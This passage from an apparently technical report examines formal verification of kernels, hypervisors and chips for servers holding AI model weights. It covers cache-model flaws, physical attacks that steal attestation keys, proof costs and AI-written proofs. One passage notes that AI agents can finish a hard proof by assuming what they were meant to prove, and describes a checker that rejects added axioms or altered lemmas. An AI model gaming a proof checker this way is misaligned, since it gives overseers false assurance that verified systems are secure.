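The assumptions about the compiler and the assembly code are in the same position as the single-core assumption. seL4's tools check the compiler's output, the mCertiKOS and Komodo proofs cover assembly, and Serval works on the complete binary. The seL4 Foundation considers combining such proofs in one framework hard but clearly possible. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) supports that view with a proof of the whole xv6 kernel, the small teaching system from which Hyperkernel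 started. The kernel's 6,657 lines of C and assembly compile to 8,725 RISC-V instructions. AI agents wrote the proof, and its trusted parts include the proof checker and a model of the RISC-V machine with its memory and devices.

Proofs can also remove boot code from the trusted computing base. Besides Serval's results, the seL4 Foundation says its developers proved an earlier version of seL4's boot code correct against a precise, executable specification. But a commercial server runs a lot of firmware before the kernel starts. The makers of the chips and circuit boards supply this firmware and often keep its source code secret, so outsiders can't verify it without their help.

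A proof can show that attestation software computes hashes correctly and doesn't attest to the wrong program. The signing key must also stay inside the chip, but that depends on hardware and physical security, so the proof can't show it.

### A proof with the wrong hardware model

Every proof about software relies on a model of the hardware, and that model can leave out something that matters. Prosper is a research hypervisor for Arm processors that can run Linux as a guest. Its developers proved that a guest couldn't break memory isolation, but their model of the processor had no caches.

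To create a page table, a guest wrote it in its own memory and asked the hypervisor to approve it. The hypervisor checked that the table didn't let the guest write to memory outside its own or to any page table. In the model, each memory location held one value, so the table the hypervisor checked was always the table the processor used.

On an Arm processor, the cache and main memory can hold different values for the same location. The hardware normally hides the difference, but Prosper let guests choose which of their mappings used the cache. A guest that mapped one location both with and without the cache could expose the difference. The hypervisor might then approve a harmless page table, and the processor might later use a different one. Researchers demonstrated this behavior on real Arm processors. x86 processors with a feature called self-snooping appear to be immune.

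This was worse than an ordinary timing channel, which doesn't contradict most confidentiality theorems because they don't cover timing. Prosper's theorem covered memory isolation, and it was false on real hardware even though every step of the proof was valid.

The repair reserves a region of memory that all software must access through the cache, and the hypervisor accepts page tables only from that region. It changed 45 lines of the hypervisor, added 35 lines to the guest's Linux kernel, and slowed the system by at most 1%. The researchers also gave a machine-checked proof that, under certain conditions, results from the model without caches remain true on a processor with caches. Tao and colleagues later dealt with Arm's reordering of memory accesses in a similar way. The cache work took three person-months and covers integrity on one core with one level of cache. The team checked the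 hypervisor's repaired design but left its binary for later.

seL4's proof makes a similar simplification. The seL4 Foundation says that the proof leaves out cache consistency, and that it assumes the kernel's handling of caches and of the TLB never affects how the kernel behaves. This deserves particular attention on an Arm weight server, because device drivers often map memory without caching.

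### Proving the hardware

In 2018, researchers disclosed the Spectre and Meltdown attacks. Lau (2026), in *Foundational Verification of Hardware Against Timing-Channel-Aware Contracts*, writes that they affected nearly every high-performance processor since the mid-1990s. Such processors predict which instructions will come next and run them early. If a prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the discarded instructions have already changed the cache. Another program can sometimes recover secrets from those changes by timing its own memory accesses. A related attack, Foreshadow, extracted SGX's main cryptographic keys.

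A proof about a kernel cannot change how the processor works. Lau instead proved properties of processor circuits. The specification for the first design gives each enclave its own imaginary machine, connected to the others only through a defined interface. When a core switches to another enclave, a new machine replaces the old one. The theorem states that enclaves sharing the real chip behave, in every clock cycle, as they would on these separate machines.

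Separate machines have no common cache, so a leak through a shared cache would violate the specification. So would a leak through any other shared part, including parts that nobody has yet thought to attack.

The chip is a multicore RISC-V design that divides its resources among enclaves in advance and erases leftover state at each switch. The specification is 280 lines long. The version with caches has 2,850 lines of hardware code and 17,750 lines of proof.

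Lau gives an example of a mistake that testing might miss. A designer could clear the cache quickly by numbering each switch between enclaves and ignoring any cached data with an old number. But the counter eventually overflows and restarts, and old data then looks current. The specification rules out this design. Even if the designer prevents the overflow, the counter affects how long an enclave takes to run, so the specification has to permit an enclave to learn how many switches have occurred.

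A program can also leak its own secrets through its running time, even on a machine it doesn't share. Lau's second proof covers a simple processor and a contract that lists what may affect a program's timing, such as the memory addresses it uses. Under the contract, a multiplication may finish sooner if one of the numbers is zero. If a chip with this feature ran a language model, the chip's timing could reveal something about which weights are zero without violating the contract.

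This work proves that a chip's design is correct instead of assuming it, at least for small chips. Lau's processors run instructions in order and are much simpler than a server processor, and the proofs don't cover effects such as power consumption. No comparable proof appears to exist for a commercial server processor or a GPU.

A software proof can't establish that a chip already on sale matches the proof's model of it. For example, when a processor has no instruction to clear one of its components, the kernel can try to push out the old data by loading new data. In seL4's work on time protection, Sison's group found it infeasible to verify that this method works, because the proof would need the manufacturer's exact rules for what each cache discards.

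### Physical attacks and authorised people

None of the six proofs covers an attacker who physically tampers with the machine. The memory encryption in Intel's and AMD's processors was meant to help protect against such tampering. In October 2025, academic teams published three attacks, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, which defeated that encryption with a device connected between the processor and its memory. The equipment cost about $50 for Battering RAM and less than $1,000 for each of the others. TEE.fail worked on machines with DDR5, the current generation of server memory, and defeated the features that protect confidential virtual machines.

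The most serious result for a weight server is that WireTap and TEE.fail recovered attestation keys, which Intel processors use to prove what software they are running. Someone with such a key can make an unprotected computer look like a protected one, and a company that trusts the false evidence might send that computer the decryption key for its weights. TEE.fail also says that forged evidence could undermine NVIDIA's confidential mode. A company that owns its machines can reduce this risk by accepting attestations only from machines on its own list.

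Intel and AMD replied that these physical attacks are outside the threat models of their products, and AMD said it planned no fix. NVIDIA also excludes sophisticated physical attacks. This is consistent with what the vendors had promised, but a customer who needs physical protection has to get it from locked rooms, guards and tamper detection, because software proofs cannot provide it.

A proof can give partial protection against people with legitimate access. The four-domain policy keeps the weights from operators who use only M, but not from whoever chooses the release component or controls the key that decrypts the weights. A company can require several people to approve each new version of the server's software and release the key only to approved versions, but a theorem can't establish that those people are honest.

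### What the proofs cost

This table puts the published sizes and costs side by side, including the two newer projects.

| System | Code (lines) | Proof (lines) | Reported effort | Not counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,830 | 27,756 | 51 person-months | Earlier correctness and integrity proofs |
| mCertiKOS | About 3,350 | 6,285 | No comparable figure | Over 200,000 lines of earlier proofs |
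| Komodo | 2,710 | 18,655 | About 24 person-months | Earlier proof of the hashing routine |
| NiStar | 3,155 | 716, plus a solver | 6 weeks for one person | Most of the design and programming |
| SeKVM | 3,800 | 32,700, with specifications | 24 person-months | Splitting KVM, cryptographic library |
| Nitro Isolation Engine | Unpublished | About 330,000, with models | Unpublished | Unclear |
| Lau's enclave chip | 2,850 | 17,750 | No total | Proof that the chip computes correctly |
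| xv6 | 6,657 | 1.6 million | 102 days | Cost of running the AI agents |

These numbers are a poor basis for ranking the methods. The seL4 and mCertiKOS figures cover only what was added to prove confidentiality, while Komodo's and SeKVM's also include the correctness proofs. For NiStar, the solver did work that would take many pages of proof in Isabelle.

Published figures differ a lot even for the same proof. Besides the earlier estimates of 11 and 25 person-years for seL4's functional correctness, two recent papers give about 20. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the project produced more than 100,000 lines of proof, while *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports roughly 200,000. The line counts probably differ because the proofs have grown since 2009.

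For a company that updates its servers often, the work of maintaining the proofs may matter more than the work of writing them. How much maintenance they need depends on which part changes. SeKVM's proofs needed no changes for a newer version of Linux, while one change to seL4's specification broke hundreds of proofs. Lau added a branch predictor, which guesses the program's next instruction, to the enclave chip in about a day without changing the specification or the Rocq (formerly Coq) proof. Adding caches took three to four weeks because they hold secrets that the chip has to clear.

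On a weight server, the inference program and the model would change most often, and under the four-domain policy neither needs a proof. The kernel and the release component would change less often, but each change could require weeks of expert work.

### AI-written proofs

AI models could reduce that work, though early results were modest. *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (2025) describes an AI agent that proved 30.9% of a set of lemmas about programs, as well as 12 lemmas about memory-management code in Linux.

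Zhang and colleagues trained a small model, with 7 billion parameters, to write Isabelle proofs and had it re-prove existing theorems about seL4, including theorems about confidentiality. It proved 341 of 660 overall (52%), and 101 of 233 (43%) in the file that contains the main noninterference theorem.

The test was easier than writing a new proof because Zhang and colleagues gave the model the definitions and lemmas that the human proof had used. Finding those is a large part of an expert's work. The model also had up to 256 attempts at each theorem, although it proved 37% of all the theorems within five attempts. Its successful proofs were short, averaging about two steps each (670 steps for 341 theorems).

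He and colleagues had a model suggest one step at a time, while other tools repaired faulty steps and discarded dead ends. This method re-proved 77.6% of the seL4 theorems they tested, including some about information flow. For proofs of more than 10 lines, the success rate fell to around 20%, and the theorems it proved accounted for only 36.2% of the lines in the human proofs. He and colleagues also estimate that the method would save experts 71.1% of their effort, but they simulated this by having the model finish proofs that humans had begun and didn't measure how much time real engineers would save.

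Both of those projects trained small models. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, used Claude Opus 4.7, a general-purpose model, without training it for proofs. They gave it one lemma at a time, with up to 30 tries at each, and returned the proof checker's error message after each failure. Without expert help, it proved all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, the framework that AWS used for its engine's locks, and all 217 in a set about Rust's standard libraries.

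But experts had already worked out which lemmas to prove and how each should build on earlier ones. The original proofs are also public, so some of them may have been in the model's training data.

The xv6 project went further, because its agents had no finished proof to reproduce. In 102 days, it went from an idea to a theorem about the entire kernel, and found 11 bugs in xv6. The proof is 1.6 million lines long, or about 240 lines for every line of code. A human team could hardly maintain a proof of that size, so future changes would probably need AI agents too. The paper's example of a top-level theorem is about an echo program running on xv6, which suggests that the result concerns correct behaviour rather than secrecy.

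Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, makes the even larger claim that a group of AI agents he directed for five weeks produced verified software, a compiler and a RISC-V processor design that went to a chip manufacturer. This is one person's account of his own project, and no outside group appears to have checked it yet.

Among these projects, only the two on seL4 clearly involved confidentiality, and in both, models re-proved parts of a result that people had already proved. Nobody appears to have published a new AI-written confidentiality proof for a kernel or hypervisor. The xv6 result makes such a proof look feasible, since proving correctness was the larger part of the work for seL4.

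### Why cheaper proofs leave the assumptions untested

A proof checker verifies that the theorem follows from the assumptions, but does not check the assumptions themselves. Even if AI agents had proved Prosper's theorem in an afternoon, they would have used the same processor model without caches, and the hypervisor would have been just as vulnerable.

Attempting a proof exposes some errors in a model. The xv6 project found a bug in a widely used model of RISC-V processors. Lau's contract at first omitted registers that determine where the processor jumps when an interrupt arrives, and Lau couldn't complete the proof until the contract included them.

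These discoveries are more likely when the error makes the theorem false or hard to prove, because somebody then has to investigate. An assumption that is too generous makes the proof easier. For example, leaving caches out of a model means fewer cases to consider, and no difficulty in the proof leads anyone to investigate the omission.

AI agents add a further risk because they can finish a difficult proof by assuming what they were supposed to prove. Kan and colleagues' software therefore rejected any proof that added an axiom, left a gap or altered the statement of a lemma. Checks like these stop an agent from assuming or changing the statement that people wrote, but they can't determine whether that statement describes the real machine.

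People therefore have to spend their time on the specification, the policy and the hardware model. These are usually much shorter than the proofs, though in Komodo they still run to thousands of lines.

Reducing the work needed for proofs could still help indirectly. Teams have often left caches, reordered memory accesses or additional cores out of their models because including them would have taken too much work. If AI agents do most of that work, a team can use a more realistic model. Somebody still has to compare that model with real chips. Outsiders can't yet write a detailed model of a GPU, because its manufacturer publishes too little about how it works.
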